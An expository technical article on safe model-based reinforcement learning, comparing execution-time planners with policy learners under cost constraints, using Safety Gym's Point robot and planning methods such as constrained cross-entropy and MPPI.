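# Safe control with model-based reinforcement learning: planning at execution time and policy learning compared

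## Background: control under a cost limit and learned models

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid unsafe behaviour while it earns the reward. In model-based methods, the agent also learns to predict the results of its actions. It can search these predictions for a safe course of action each time it must act, or use them beforehand to train a safe policy. Both approaches start from the same formal problem and the same kind of learned model.

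### A robot with goals and hazards

Point is the simplest robot in a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. It moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Its goal is a green circle on the floor. When Point enters the circle, the goal moves to a new random place and the task continues. The floor also has hazards, which are flat circles that Point can drive through but should not.

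The *state* at time step t, written s_t, is everything that bears on what happens next: position, speed, heading, where the hazards are. The *action* a_t is a pair of numbers, one for each actuator. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The *reward* is a number that arrives after every step, here a bonus for moving towards the goal and another for reaching it. The agent's aim is the expected sum of rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

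$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \dots\big]$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Nothing in this formula keeps Point out of the hazards, and the shortest route to the goal may well cross one. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward, but would have to guess how large to make it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer cannot check before training whether a penalty is right. A small penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and a severe one may stop the agent from learning anything.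 They propose that the designer instead choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm find the fine that achieves it.

The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition, in which a *cost* signal C sits alongside the reward and has its own limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

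J_C is the same expected sum as J_R, with cost in place of reward. A problem with several kinds of harm can have several costs, each with its own limit. For Point, the cost is 1 on every step inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues drop the discount and add up costs over an episode of 1,000 steps, with d = 25, so the constraint allows an average of at most 25 unsafe steps per episode.

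Many algorithms use the discounted sum instead, which changes what the number 25 means because costs late in the episode hardly count. With γ = 0.99, a robot that spends the first 25 of its 1,000 steps in a hazard has a discounted cost of about 22. If it spends the last 25 steps there, the discounted cost is about 0.001.

Someone also has to write the cost function, which won't discourage the policy from causing harms that the designer forgot to include. Ray and colleagues accept this criticism but answer that agents can learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward does.

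### An average limit and a limit on every step

A cost limit of 25 still permits harm. Suppose the Point robot clips the edge of a hazard in every episode and spends exactly 25 steps inside. Its expected cost is 25, so it satisfies the constraint. Another policy might avoid hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spend 250 steps in one in the tenth. Its expected cost is also 25, so the two policies count as equally safe under the CMDP. That may be acceptable if the hazard is a patch of rough carpet, but both policies are useless if it is a stairwell.

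Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real constraints are of the stairwell sort. A car must not collide at any moment, and a robot that holds a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. They therefore require the cost of every single transition to stay below a threshold:

$$C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every } t$$

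With a 0/1 cost and w = 0, one unsafe step breaks the rule, so both of Point's policies fail.

There are also intermediate constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and works out how they relate. In one, the total cost of an episode must stay within the limit with probability 1. The policy that always spends 25 steps in a hazard satisfies this constraint, but the one that occasionally spends 250 does not. Another formulation caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any hazard entry per episode can use an ordinary CMDP with an undiscounted cost limit of 0.01. This is stricter than necessary, since one entry usually lasts several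 steps. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound on this probability, because a probability can never exceed 1.

When d = 0, the limit on average cost is equivalent to the per-step rule, because costs are never negative and can only average zero if they are all zero. But no finite number of trials can confirm that an expected cost is exactly zero. Methods that guarantee safety at every step therefore rely on assumptions. According to Zhao and colleagues, some assume known dynamics and others assume an initial policy that is already safe. They also distinguish safety during training from safety after convergence. A policy can be safe after convergence even if it caused a lot of damage during a long training period.

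### Learning the model from data

A designer may not know the dynamics, reward or cost that a controller needs for prediction. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after a given state and action. A *learned model*, usually a neural network, estimates these unknowns from recorded transitions, each of which holds a state, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) fit the dynamics by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and observed next states. The model can have separate outputs for the reward and cost. Where the hazards' positions are known, a program can instead compute the cost directly by checking whether the robot's predicted position falls inside a hazard's circle. A drawback of learning the cost is that the robot gathers fewer examples of cost 1 as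 it behaves better.

The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Run some policy on the real robot and record the transitions.
2. Fit the model to all the records so far.
3. Use the model to choose better actions or to improve the policy.
4. Run the improved behaviour on the real robot, add the new records, and go back to step 2.

The repetition matters because the first data come from clumsy behaviour and cover only the places where that behaviour led. A Point that has only moved slowly has no data on braking at full speed. According to Gammelli and colleagues, a single pass is enough for well-behaved systems whose data already cover the relevant states and actions. Dyna-Q, an early algorithm, is at the other extreme and repeats the loop at every time step. It takes one real action, updates its estimates of how good each action is, updates the model, and then updates those estimates n more times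 using transitions that the model generates.

A model can predict several steps ahead by taking each predicted state and the next action as its next input. The resulting sequence of predictions is called an *imagined rollout*. Errors can build up because each prediction after the first starts from the one before it.

A single network's prediction looks just as definite where it had no training examples as where it had thousands. Engineers therefore train an *ensemble*, which is several networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights. The members tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are thin, so their disagreement is a rough measure of ignorance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) names probabilistic ensembles as an example of how model-based methods quantify model error. In these, each member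 predicts a spread as well as a mean, which helps to separate randomness in the world, such as a slipping wheel, from lack of data. Gammelli and colleagues score an action sequence by its average return over several plausible models. Averaging costs can understate the risk. If one model in five predicts 100 unsafe steps and the other four predict none, the mean is 20, which is under a limit of 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes account of each sampled model separately. In one of its experiments, five members were enough to keep the agent safe throughout learning, and a larger ensemble widened the safety margin but slightly reduced performance. The method first trains its networks on existing data, because the uncertainty estimates of a model that starts from scratch are usually poor.

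Some robots receive camera images instead of a list of coordinates. Predicting the next image pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation, most of it spent on floor and walls. A latent *world model* first compresses each image into a short vector of numbers, the latent state, and then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Small additional networks estimate the reward and the cost from that vector. These models usually also keep some memory of earlier steps, because a single image does not show the robot's speed or a hazard behind it. Imagined rollouts run entirely in the compressed space, so they need little enough computation to be generated in large numbers. The compression is the weak point for safety. If the vector leaves out a small hazard, later predictions cannot recover it, and an engineer cannot check a latent state against a floor plan as easily as a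 pair of coordinates.

A rollout has to stop somewhere, and the harm may come after it stops. A *critic* is a learned estimate of everything that follows from a given state under a given policy. The reward critic estimates future reward. The cost critic, which rests on the cost value functions that Achiam and colleagues define, estimates

$$V_C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma C(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 C(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \dots \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big]$$

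Suppose Point is ten steps away from a hazard, will take 20 steps to cross it, and will meet no other hazard. Its present cost is 0, but with γ = 0.99 an accurate cost critic gives about 16.5. If the policy brakes in time, the correct value in the same state is 0. The usual training method moves the estimate for each state towards the observed cost plus γ times the estimate for the next state, so the cost of a hazard gradually spreads back to the estimates for earlier states on the path to it.

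### Safety Gym and the three measures

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from a few simulated tasks. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, counts Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Its robots are Point; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. Each robot can be set to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The obstacles include hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Of the 18 environments with constraints, half have few obstacles and half have many. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every 1,000-step episode, so a robot cannot rely on a memorised route.

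The software underlying Safety Gym stopped receiving updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark and added a racing car, a four-legged Ant, speed-limit tasks and more realistic camera-based tasks. They also tested PPO, a standard model-free algorithm that ignores cost. It accumulated about 48 units of cost per episode on the easier Point goal task, nearly twice the limit of 25, and about 400 on the Car button task.

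Many benchmark studies, including that of Ji and colleagues, compare finished policies by two measures. *Return* is the average total reward per episode, and *episode cost* is the average total cost per episode, which is compared with the limit. Neither measure includes the costs incurred during training, so Ray and colleagues propose a third, the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of real steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. They concede that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe episodes can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a long run can average out a very unsafe start. They rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of return.

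Small differences in results on these tasks deserve little weight. On the easier Point goal task, Ji and colleagues compared two implementations of the same algorithm, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost. One finished at 1.5 times the cost limit and the other at 0.77 times.

Model-free methods improve a policy directly from real experience. Ray and colleagues observe that the standard ones, which keep no store of past experience, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". In their experiments, the Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a run exactly at the permitted cost rate would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. These do no harm in a simulator, but they would be ruinous on a real machine among people.

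## Two ways to use the model, and how methods are classified

Suppose the Point robot has learned an accurate model and is driving towards its goal with a hazard in the way. If its controller is a *planner*, it uses the model at every time step to simulate several hundred action sequences. It discards those that enter the hazard, carries out the first action of the best remaining sequence, and repeats the process from the new state. If its controller is a *learner*, it runs its simulations during training. At execution time, it feeds the current state into a policy network and carries out the action the network outputs.

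Planning at execution time differs from policy learning in that the agent uses the model to predict the results of possible actions when it has to act. Engineers could delete a policy learner's prediction network after training and the robot would drive exactly as before, but a planner could not choose an action without its network.

The classification has to depend on whether a method runs the prediction network during execution, because some learners still need another part of the model then. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) proposes LAMBDA, a method for robots with cameras. LAMBDA passes every new image through its world model to get the latent state that the policy takes as input. This part of the model runs at every step, but it only estimates the robot's present situation and doesn't compare possible futures, so LAMBDA is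 a learner.

The two kinds also use computation differently. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) explains that a planner works on the agent's current state and usually discards its estimates once it has chosen an action. A learner spreads the work over many states, well before the agent meets them, and stores the result, so it can act quickly. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a learner to its family of planners because planning at every step took too long for some real-time uses. Planners, however, are easier to adjust. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) points out that engineers can give a planner new constraints at deployment, while a trained policy network offers little such flexibility.

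### The names in use

Researchers have several pairs of names for this distinction:

| Source | Model predicts when the agent acts | Model predicts only during training |
|---|---|---|
| Alver and Precup | decision-time planning | background planning |
| Huang and colleagues | online planning | background planning |
| As and colleagues | online MPC scheme | offline policy optimisation |
| Gammelli and colleagues | model-based planning | model-based policy optimisation |

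"Background planning" is the name most likely to mislead, because a background planner is a learner. The usage goes back to Dyna, the framework Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, which includes Dyna-Q. In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) concedes that "planning" seems an odd word for a method that trains on simulated experience. The word is used because planning, in this broad sense, covers any extra computation that improves behaviour without more interaction with the environment.

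"Offline" is ambiguous too. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects no new data. LAMBDA keeps collecting data, so its policy optimisation is offline only in the sense that it does not happen while the agent is choosing an action.

Alver and Precup take the terms "decision-time planning" and "background planning" from the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto. In their account, decision-time planning developed in domains such as board games, where the program had the exact rules and enough time to compute. Background planning developed for unknown environments that needed fast responses, such as simple grid worlds and video games. Once agents could learn models from experience, researchers began to apply both methods to the same tasks.

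A two-way split is coarse. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2023) also classifies methods by the states from which planning starts, the budgets for planning and real data, and how the planning works. None of these criteria concerns safety, so safety needs a separate criterion.

### When the model is used, and how the limit is enforced

Huang and colleagues describe "Lagrangian-based" and "planning-based" methods as the two main strands of safe reinforcement learning, but a method can be both or neither. "Planning-based" describes when the agent uses its model, and "Lagrangian-based" describes how it keeps cost under the limit.

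There are three common ways to enforce the limit. Suppose Point can take a shortcut with a predicted reward of 12 and one step inside a hazard, or a detour with a predicted reward of 8 and no steps inside a hazard.

*Rejection* discards every option whose predicted cost is above a set limit and picks the best of the rest. If the limit is zero, Point takes the detour no matter how good the shortcut is.

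A *fixed penalty* subtracts a constant λ from the score for each unit of cost. The shortcut scores 9 and wins when λ = 3, but scores 7 and loses when λ = 5.

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a price that the algorithm adjusts. In its simplest form, with a step size η, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

If λ starts at 3, Point takes the shortcut. If its costs then exceed the limit d, λ rises, and once λ passes 4, Point takes the detour. If costs stay below the limit, λ falls. The agent may behave unsafely while λ is still too low.

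Crossing the two questions gives six cells:

| How the method enforces the limit | Planner | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | robust cross-entropy planning, SafeLOOP, SafeDreamer OSRP | |
| Fixed penalty | MPC-CEM, MPC-random | SMBPO |
| Lagrange multiplier | SafeDreamer OSRP-Lag | LAMBDA, MBPPO-Lagrangian, SafeDreamer BSRP-Lag |

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces robust cross-entropy planning, which evaluates each action sequence by the highest cost that any member of an ensemble predicts. SafeLOOP, by Sikchi and colleagues, limits the predicted cost within the horizon. MPC-CEM and MPC-random are baselines that Liu and colleagues built by adding a large fixed penalty to ordinary planners.

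Among the learners, SMBPO, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), trains its policy on short imagined rollouts with a penalty constant C. It has no multiplier, but its experiments include methods with one as baselines. MBPPO-Lagrangian, which Huang and colleagues credit to Jayant and Bhatnagar, combines an ensemble of models with a multiplier and PPO updates.

SafeDreamer appears three times because it is a family of methods. OSRP (online safety-reward planning) rejects sequences at each step. OSRP-Lag does the same but ranks the remaining sequences by reward minus cost, with the cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, so it belongs in two rows. BSRP-Lag (the B is for "background") trains a policy with a multiplier and then uses that policy to act. Huang and colleagues give SafeDreamer a single row in their table of methods, with a tick in every column, although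 different ticks apply to different variants.

Their "Lagrangian-based" column is also loose, since it includes Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam and colleagues). *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) contrasts that algorithm with algorithms that adapt a multiplier, because Constrained Policy Optimization solves for the constraint analytically at each policy update.

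An algorithm could fill the empty cell by sampling many candidate policies, using the model to estimate how safe each one is, and discarding the unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method that selects policies in much this way, though without a model. However, a learner usually has a single policy that it changes in small steps, which suits a penalty better than outright rejection. A planner can reject unsafe options more easily because it already has a list of candidate sequences.

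The grid helps in interpreting experiments. If LAMBDA beats robust cross-entropy planning, the cause could be the training of a policy, the multiplier, or something else, since the two methods differ on both axes. Comparing robust cross-entropy planning with MPC-CEM makes the cause much easier to identify, because both plan with the same models and sample trajectories the same way, but handle the constraint differently. Comparing SafeDreamer's OSRP-Lag with BSRP-Lag comes closest to isolating the effect of planning at execution time, but does not fully isolate it because OSRP-Lag also adds a rejection step.

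### Borderline cases

Safe SLAC, the method of Hogewind and colleagues, trains a latent model to predict the next image, reward and cost, but never generates imagined rollouts. The model turns a history of camera images into a latent state, and the policy and critics learn from real transitions expressed in terms of that state. The method therefore doesn't use predictions to choose actions, as a planner would, or to produce training experience, as the learners in the grid do. Huang and colleagues leave both planning columns blank for it. Even with its multiplier, Safe SLAC is closest to a model-free method that learns from preprocessed input.

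Comparing Safe SLAC with LAMBDA gives a rough idea of how imagined rollouts affect training time and the number of real samples needed. On the easier Point goal task, Hogewind and colleagues trained Safe SLAC for a million steps in 10 hours and 14 minutes, against 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware. On the harder Point goal task, Safe SLAC needed about 40% more real samples to match LAMBDA's performance, then exceeded it with further training. Each figure comes from a single task, and the methods differ in more than their use of imagined rollouts.

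Some planners get candidates from a trained policy. In LOOP, which SafeLOOP builds on, the search starts from a mixture of the policy's proposals and the previous step's plan with some noise. SafeDreamer's planner adds sequences from a policy trained for reward to its random ones. Alver and Precup classify any method with an online planning component as decision-time planning, which makes these hybrids planners. That is sensible here, since the search selects the final plan and the safety check happens inside it. But the boundary is one of degree. If the search considered only one sequence, supplied by the policy, the planner would simply do what the policy proposed.

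A *filter* uses a short prediction to check whether each action a policy proposes is safe, and replaces the action if it isn't. Liu and colleagues cite several methods that add such model-based checks to policies trained without constraints. The filter handles safety by planning, since the agent consults a prediction before acting, while the policy handles reward. The safety check therefore shares any weakness of short-horizon planning. For example, a filter that looks one step ahead will allow full speed towards a hazard until the last step, when it may be too late to brake.

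Some filters don't need a model at execution time. One of the baselines in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* rejects actions that a safety critic rates as too risky. The critic is a trained network that estimates risk without any rollout, so this filter doesn't make its agent a planner. The same is true of a second trained policy that steps in to reduce violations, such as the "shield policy" that *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) adds to a learner.

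### The argument for learners

As and colleagues criticise the planner of Liu and colleagues as myopic, and they recommend learned models for their sample efficiency. Huang and colleagues likewise warn that planning over a limited horizon can produce unsafe decisions. Put together and spelled out, the case for learners runs as follows:

1. A planner compares the results of its actions only over the next H steps.
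2. Some harm and some reward come later than that, and depend on what the agent does now.
3. A learner avoids the problem, because its policy takes account of long-term reward and cost.
4. A learner also gains sample efficiency from the model, because imagined experience replaces much of the real experience.

The conclusion is that a designer who has a learned model should use it to train a policy.

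Premise 1 is true of a planner that ignores reward and cost after step H. Keeping H small helps because computation grows exponentially with the horizon, as Sikchi and colleagues note. With three possible actions per step, there are more than 14 million sequences of 15 steps. Planners that sample sequences try only a tiny fraction of them. But a planner can also add a critic's estimate of reward or cost after step H. SafeLOOP does this for reward, and SafeDreamer's OSRP-Lag does it for both. The criticism from As and colleagues is narrower than premise 1, because they object only to short horizons without critics.

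Whether premise 2 matters depends on the robot and the task. If Point can stop well within H steps, it can avoid a fixed hazard without planning further ahead. A heavy vehicle that needs more than H steps to stop could enter an irrecoverable state before any predicted sequence includes a collision.

Premise 3 overstates the advantage of learners. Their imagined rollouts are also short, lasting 15 steps in BSRP-Lag. Later costs affect the policy only through the cost critic, so a learner with a bad cost critic could be about as short-sighted as a planner that has no cost critic. The more important difference between methods may therefore be the critic, which either kind can have.

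Premise 4 compares learners with model-free methods, but it should compare them with planners. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) reports that its learner matched model-free performance with 10 to 20 times fewer training samples. Liu and colleagues report a gain of several orders of magnitude over model-free methods for a planner. Both results are evidence for using a model. Evidence for learners over planners would have to show that learners need less real experience.

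The argument also omits model error. A learner can build the model's mistakes into its policy during training, while a planner can act on them directly at any step, so the choice between them depends partly on which of these does more damage.

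## How a planner chooses a safe action at each step

Point's two actuators accept any value within a range, so a planner cannot try every action sequence. It has to find a good, safe one after trying a few hundred or a few thousand. Most planners sample sequences at random, keep the best ones and sample again near those. A newer alternative uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each action would change the predicted reward and safety.

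### The constrained cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is a general search procedure that repeatedly fits a probability distribution to its own best samples. Wen and Topcu (2018) added a constraint to it in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version samples full sets of policy weights and tests each set by running the policy, without a learned model. Planners use the same procedure but sample action sequences and test them with imagined rollouts. SafeDreamer's planner and the robust planner of Liu and colleagues both work this way.

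For Point, a sequence over a horizon of H steps is a list of 2H numbers, one per actuator per step. The planner keeps a mean and a spread for each number and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N sequences at random from this distribution.
2. Roll each one through the model and add up its predicted reward (its return) and its predicted cost.
3. Discard every sequence whose cost is over the limit.
4. Keep the k remaining sequences with the highest returns. These are the *elites*.
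5. Reset the mean and spread to those of the elites.
6. Repeat from step 1 until the spread is small or the time runs out.
7. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, observe the new state and start again.

Planners usually begin the next search from the old plan, shifted forward by one step, so that they don't have to start from nothing.

Here is one round with six sequences, a cost limit of 1 and two elites:

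| Sequence | Return | Cost | Within the limit? | Elite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | no | no |
| B | 8 | 2 | no | no |
| C | 7 | 0 | yes | yes |
| D | 6 | 1 | yes | yes |
| E | 5 | 0 | yes | no |
| F | 3 | 0 | yes | no |

An ordinary cross-entropy planner would keep A and B and look for similar sequences, which would also drive through hazards. The constrained version keeps C and D. It prefers D to E, even though E has zero cost, because reducing a sequence's cost further below the limit doesn't improve its ranking.

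Suppose the first driving command is 0.4 in C and 0.2 in D. The new mean for that command is 0.3 and the new standard deviation is 0.1, so the next six samples will mostly have values near 0.3. Wen and Topcu's update instead weights each elite by its return, which gives a mean of about 0.31, and then moves the old distribution only part of the way toward the result.

Averaging the elites can produce an unsafe plan. If C passes a hazard on the left and D passes it on the right, their mean may go straight through the hazard. A planner can avoid this by carrying out the best single elite, as Liu and colleagues do, or by checking the mean with the model before using it.

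The procedure also needs a rule for when too few sequences are within the limit. Suppose Point is now closer to the hazard and the six samples have returns and costs of (9,5), (8,4), (7,3), (6,4), (5,2) and (3,1). Only the last is within the limit, but the planner needs two elites. Wen and Topcu then ignore return altogether and keep the two sequences with the lowest costs, (3,1) and (5,2). If C₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest cost among the samples and d is the limit, the full rule is:

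$$
\text{elites} =
\begin{cases}
\text{the } k \text{ sequences with the lowest cost} & \text{if } C_{(k)} > d \\
\text{the } k \text{ sequences with the highest return among those with } C \le d & \text{if } C_{(k)} \le d
\end{cases}
$$

The search therefore reduces cost until enough samples are within the limit, and only then increases reward. It doesn't need a safe starting point. In Wen and Topcu's experiments, a simulated robot had 30 steps to reach a goal region, and in some versions of the task it also had to avoid a bad region. Their method found policies within the limit in all four versions. Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization either needed far more samples to find one or converged to a policy that exceeded the limit.

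Wen and Topcu also prove that, under certain conditions, their search converges to a stable solution, which may be only a local optimum. One condition is that the number of samples grows without limit from round to round. A planner that must act several times a second runs only a few rounds of fixed size, so the proof does not apply to it.

### Judging each sequence with several models

The steps above treat the model's predictions as correct. The robust cross-entropy planner of Liu and colleagues allows for error by taking, at each step, the worst cost that any of the B networks in its ensemble predicts. It averages the reward over the networks:

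$$
\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s^b_{t+1}), \qquad
\hat C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \beta^t\, \max_{b}\, c(s^b_{t+1})
$$

Here s^b is the state that network b predicts, and c is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one. The planner accepts a sequence only if no network predicts a violation. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each of four networks wrongly flagged 5% of safe sequences, independently of the others, the planner would reject about 19% of safe sequences.

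The discount factors are also very unequal, with γ = 0.98 for reward and β = 0.4 for cost. This doesn't affect which sequences the planner accepts, because any predicted violation gives a positive cost, but it matters when every sampled sequence is unsafe and the planner ranks them by cost. A sequence that is unsafe only on the first step has a cost of 1. One that is safe on the first step and unsafe on the next seven has a cost of about 0.67, so the planner prefers it. This preference only delays harm, but it is defensible for a planner that searches again after one step and may find a way to avoid the later violations.

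This fallback applies in fewer cases than Wen and Topcu's, because Liu and colleagues rank samples by cost only when none is safe. If some samples are safe but fewer than k, only those become the elites. If just one is safe, the fitted spread is zero, which meets the stopping rule. The search then ends, and the planner carries out that sequence, however poor its return.

Liu and colleagues train a classifier to recognize unsafe states, because their planner has no formula for them. The classifier learns from the only safety signal available, which is 1 when the robot enters a hazard or touches a vase. Because violations are rare, a classifier that labeled every state safe would be right most of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. The classifier is an ensemble of decision trees, partly because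 an ensemble handles such unbalanced data better than a single neural network.

They tested the planner in Safety Gym in 2020, with Point and Car on the easier and harder goal tasks. Each search drew 500 sequences of eight steps per round, kept 12 elites and ran for about eight rounds at most. The baselines were the fixed-penalty planners MPC-CEM and MPC-random, with the same learned models. MPC-random drew 5,000 sequences once and took the best. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs:

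| Task | Robust cross-entropy | MPC-CEM | MPC-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goal task | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, harder goal task | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier goal task | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder goal task | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner had about 3 to 20 times fewer violations than the baselines, but earned a slightly lower reward. Three runs per task is a small sample, but the gap is large and appears on all four tasks. The absolute numbers are harder to compare with other studies because Liu and colleagues changed what the robot observes. They removed some noisy sensors and replaced the benchmark's simulated lidar with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, because coordinates make the dynamics easier to learn.

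They attribute the gap to how the elites are chosen. Suppose Point is near a hazard and only 4 of the 500 sampled sequences are safe. MPC-CEM must still keep 12, so it averages the 4 safe sequences with 8 unsafe ones, and the next round's samples shift towards the hazard. The robust planner refits to only the 4 safe ones. The same criticism applies to Wen and Topcu's rule, which would also fill the remaining 8 places with unsafe sequences, although it would choose those with the lowest cost. But the rule also keeps a wider spread of samples and is less likely to stop searching too early.

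### When safe sequences are rare

Rejection can only choose among the sequences that the planner happened to draw. If a fraction p of all sequences is safe, the chance that N independent samples contain no safe one is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If each sampled action sequence has a p = 1/1,000 chance of being safe and the planner samples N = 512 of them, it finds no safe sequence about 60% of the time, even with a perfect model. Cutting that to 5% takes about 3,000 samples, and finding 12 safe elites takes 12,000 on average.

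Safe action sequences can easily be as rare as one in 1,000. Suppose half of the available actions are safe at each step, independently of what came before. Then one ten-step sequence in 1,024 is safe, but only about one twenty-step sequence in a million. A planner that samples 65,536 twenty-step sequences at random would find no safe one 94% of the time. A longer horizon lets the planner detect danger earlier, but it also makes a safe sequence harder to find by chance.

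Real planners do better than the formula suggests because they use earlier results to guide their sampling. They start from the previous plan, which was probably safe, and the fallback rule moves later rounds towards lower cost. But the fallback rule can't guide the search if every sample has the same undiscounted cost, as when each spends exactly one step in a hazard. The previous plan is also least useful just after something unexpected happens, when the robot most needs a new one.

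The problem has caused failures in practice. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a planner that accepts a sampled sequence only if it can prove it safe under every disturbance up to a set size. All the safety violations in its experiments happened because the planner found no sequence it could prove safe, either because it drew no safe sequence or because its allowance for disturbances was too conservative to accept one it drew. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025) reports the same difficulty for planners that gradually turn random noise into a trajectory. When the permitted trajectories form a very thin set, nearly all samples get a weight of zero and can't guide the search. The paper's method corrects every sample to make it feasible before scoring it.

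### Path-integral planning with penalties

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, is the other common sampling planner. It doesn't divide samples into elites and rejects. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, start from one action sequence, add random noise to make a thousand or more variants, and replace the original with a weighted average of all of them. If λ is a fixed penalty per unit of cost, the weight of sequence i is

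$$
w_i = \frac{\exp\big((R_i - \lambda C_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((R_j - \lambda C_j)/\tau\big)}
$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best sampled sequences. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the best sequence, while a large τ gives a result close to a plain average.

In the six-sequence example with τ = 1 and λ = 1, C gets 49% of the weight, but A and B, both over the limit, get 36% between them and move the average towards the hazard. With λ = 5, their share falls to about 0.01%, but D's share also falls, from 7% to 0.2%, even though its cost of 1 is within the limit. The penalty applies to every unit of cost, so MPPI can't directly represent a limit that allows one unit but not two.

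A very large penalty works almost like rejecting an action sequence. Williams and colleagues drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track with a model learned from 30 minutes of human driving, and set a penalty of 10,000 points for leaving the track. Applying the same penalty at every step worked in simulation with perfect dynamics but failed on the real car. A bump could push the car off its planned course, and most sampled sequences then left the track at some point and received negligible weight, which made the search unstable. They fixed this by multiplying the penalty by 0.9 for each step into the future. At 40 steps per second, the penalty falls to about 2 points by the end of the two-second horizon. The planner still avoids leaving the track immediately but can use sequences that leave it much later.

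Williams and colleagues compared MPPI with an ordinary cross-entropy planner that averaged the best 20% of its samples, using the same penalties for both. With the neural-network model and a target speed of 8.5 metres per second, MPPI completed every lap in both directions, while the cross-entropy planner completed 91% of laps in one direction and 85% in the other. In the best case at 11 metres per second, MPPI completed 100% of laps and the cross-entropy planner 66%, although the cross-entropy planner's successful laps were faster. The cross-entropy planner failed because it always averaged a fifth of its samples, even when some of them left the track. These results are evidence against choosing the best samples without regard to safety. They are not evidence against the constrained version, which discards unsafe samples, because Williams and colleagues did not test it.

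The size of the penalty remains a problem. *SIT-LMPC* (2026) notes that arbitrarily large penalty constants can make MPPI too cautious, and its method tries a range of penalties during planning to balance safety against performance.

A penalty does not change where the current batch of samples falls. In *C-Free-Uniform*, Cao, Moorthy and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for a simulated vehicle on cluttered maps. Only 5.6% of the trajectories that MPPI sampled were free of collisions. They then gave the sampler a goal that it could safely reach within the horizon and counted how often at least one trajectory got there without a collision. This happened 4.9% of the time with 128 samples and 9.0% of the time with 4,096.

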